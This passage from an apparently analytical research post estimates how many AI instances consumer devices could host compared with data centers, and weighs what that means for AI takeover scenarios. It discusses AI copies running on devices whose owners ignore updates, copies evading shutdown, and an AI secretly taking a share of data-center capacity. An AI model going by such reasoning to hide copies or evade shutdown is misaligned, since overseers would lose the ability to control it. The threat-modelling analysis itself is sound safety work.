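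| Owners who take part | 100%, 10% or 0.5% | 3.1 billion, 310 million or 15 million |
| Tokens a second for one worker | 8.3, 28 or 278 | 3.1 billion, 920 million or 92 million |
| Tokens a second per graphics card | 60 to 1,000 | 1.9 to 6.5 billion |
| Suitable cars | 25 to 100 million | 2.8 to 4.4 billion |

The number of capable instances depends far more on the size of the model needed than on anything about the devices. The share of owners who take part is the next most important input. The values of 10% and 0.5% are roughly the highest shares that past paid and volunteer projects attracted, respectively.

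The third row uses the estimate from METR's tests that one worker's output takes 28 to 278 tokens a second. This changes the number of workers on devices and in data centers by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays the same. However, few phones and laptops could generate even 28 tokens a second, so the higher requirement rules most of them out as capable instances.

A larger frontier model would also reduce the number of instances data centers could run. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token. Dean's forecast for early 2027 includes a model equivalent to an ordinary one with 10 trillion parameters, over 300 times as many. If output falls in proportion, data centers in the middle case could run only about 100 million instances of such a model instead of 30 billion. Devices could then run far more instances of weak models than data centers could run of the strongest one.

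### If a 16 GB device matches the 2026 frontier

Suppose that by 2030 a model with 13 billion parameters can do everything the best models of 2026 can do. Forecasts based on test scores put equal test performance around 2029, and equal performance on real work may come about a year later. At 4.5 bits per weight the model takes up 7.3 GB, so it fits on a 16 GB laptop, the better graphics cards and most of the suitable cars. Very few phones would have enough memory for it, and those phones would run it below human speed once they warmed up.

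With about 10,000 tokens of text per stream, the middle inputs give:

| Device | Free at any time | Tokens a second per device | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and ordinary desktops | 144 million | 10 | 1.4 billion |
| PCs with a graphics card of about 12 GB or more | 25 million | 70 | 1.8 billion |
| Cars | 14 million | 70 | 1.0 billion |
| Total | | | 4.2 billion |

Devices could add about 500 million capable instances running at human thinking speed by 2030 if every owner takes part, 50 million if 10% do, and 2.5 million if 0.5% do. The 500 million figure is similar to Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies.

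Thinking speed is a lenient standard for computer work. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's one-hour tasks, a laptop writing 10 tokens a second would need 3 to 28 hours per task, so it is not a capable instance unless the smaller model it runs needs far fewer tokens. A graphics card running a single stream could write about 40 tokens a second and would need between 40 minutes and 7 hours. Only graphics cards come close to meeting the definition of a capable instance, so devices could add at most about 25 million instances if every owner took part, 2.5 million if 10% did and 125,000 if 0.5% did.

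Data centers would also run the same small model. At about 1,500 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, they could run roughly 60 billion instances at human thinking speed, about 120 times as many as all the devices combined. They would also have newer models too large for the devices to hold.

This case would still be a major change. As Puri notes, most concrete AI policies so far manage risk based on how much computing power it takes to build or run a system. They would do little about a capable model that runs on a gaming PC.

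### If capable work still needs hundreds of gigabytes

Models may stop shrinking, or small models may match large ones on short tests but not on long jobs. In either case, devices could add only the 330,000 frontier-size instances calculated above, even if every owner took part. The total would be about 33,000 if 10% of owners took part, and fewer than 2,000 if 0.5% did.

If each produced 750 tokens a second, about 3,600 data-center H100-equivalents would give an AI as many instances as all the clusters and chains in the middle case. They would also be much easier to manage than 2.5 million gaming PCs.

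Phones and laptops could still do the supporting work described earlier, but this would not let more copies of the large model run outside data centers.

### What this means for the takeover argument

Devices could allow more AI copies to run when compute is scarce, but only if a model that fits on them can do the work required for a takeover and the AI can use many devices for long enough to finish that work.

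If both are true, even low participation would provide many instances. In the 16 GB case, 0.5% of owners would provide 2.5 million instances at thinking speed, or about 125,000 by the stricter standard. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but doubts that it depends on hundreds of millions of copies. If far fewer copies are enough, devices might supply them.

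AI copies on devices would also be harder to shut down than copies in data centers, mainly on machines whose owners ignored updates or wanted the AI to keep running. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so these five companies could shut down most data-center copies. PCs belong to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom rarely update their software. Still, Apple, Google and Microsoft could block a known program on most phones and PCs with an update, and carmakers could do the same for cars.

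The opposing view is that the important copies need data centers, and that copies on devices would face stronger systems there. This depends on a takeover being a contest in which relative strength matters, and on defenders keeping control of their data centers and using them for defense. In the middle case, defenders would have about 120 times as many copies of the same small model, plus larger and newer models. A few million copies on home PCs would be unlikely to beat them in a long competition in research, hacking or persuasion.

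The 120-to-1 ratio is good evidence against a takeover through slow competition, but weaker evidence against sudden, concentrated harm from an attack that needs to succeed only once. A group of copies trying to break into one poorly protected network, or help someone make a weapon, would not need to match the world's total AI capacity. The defenders would also have to notice the attack and assign enough of their own copies to it.

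Both views can overlook that the AI may already run in data centers. If it secretly used 1% of their inference capacity in the middle case, it could run about 300 million frontier-size instances at human thinking speed. That is more than half the number of small-model instances on all the world's devices in the 16 GB case, and each would probably be more capable. A company whose AI turned against it could lose control of much more than 1%. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share could reach about 80% within five years if they kept growing a third faster than the industry.

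High demand for inference would make it harder to hide copies of an AI in data centers. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens from large models was between 200 million and 4 billion a second in May 2026 and growing about tenfold a year, while supply at a fixed model size grew 3.4-fold. When customers are waiting for chips, operators have a strong reason to track down missing capacity. Scarcity could limit the number of hidden copies even if total capacity is enormous, and could make spare consumer hardware more attractive to an AI that had lost access to data centers.
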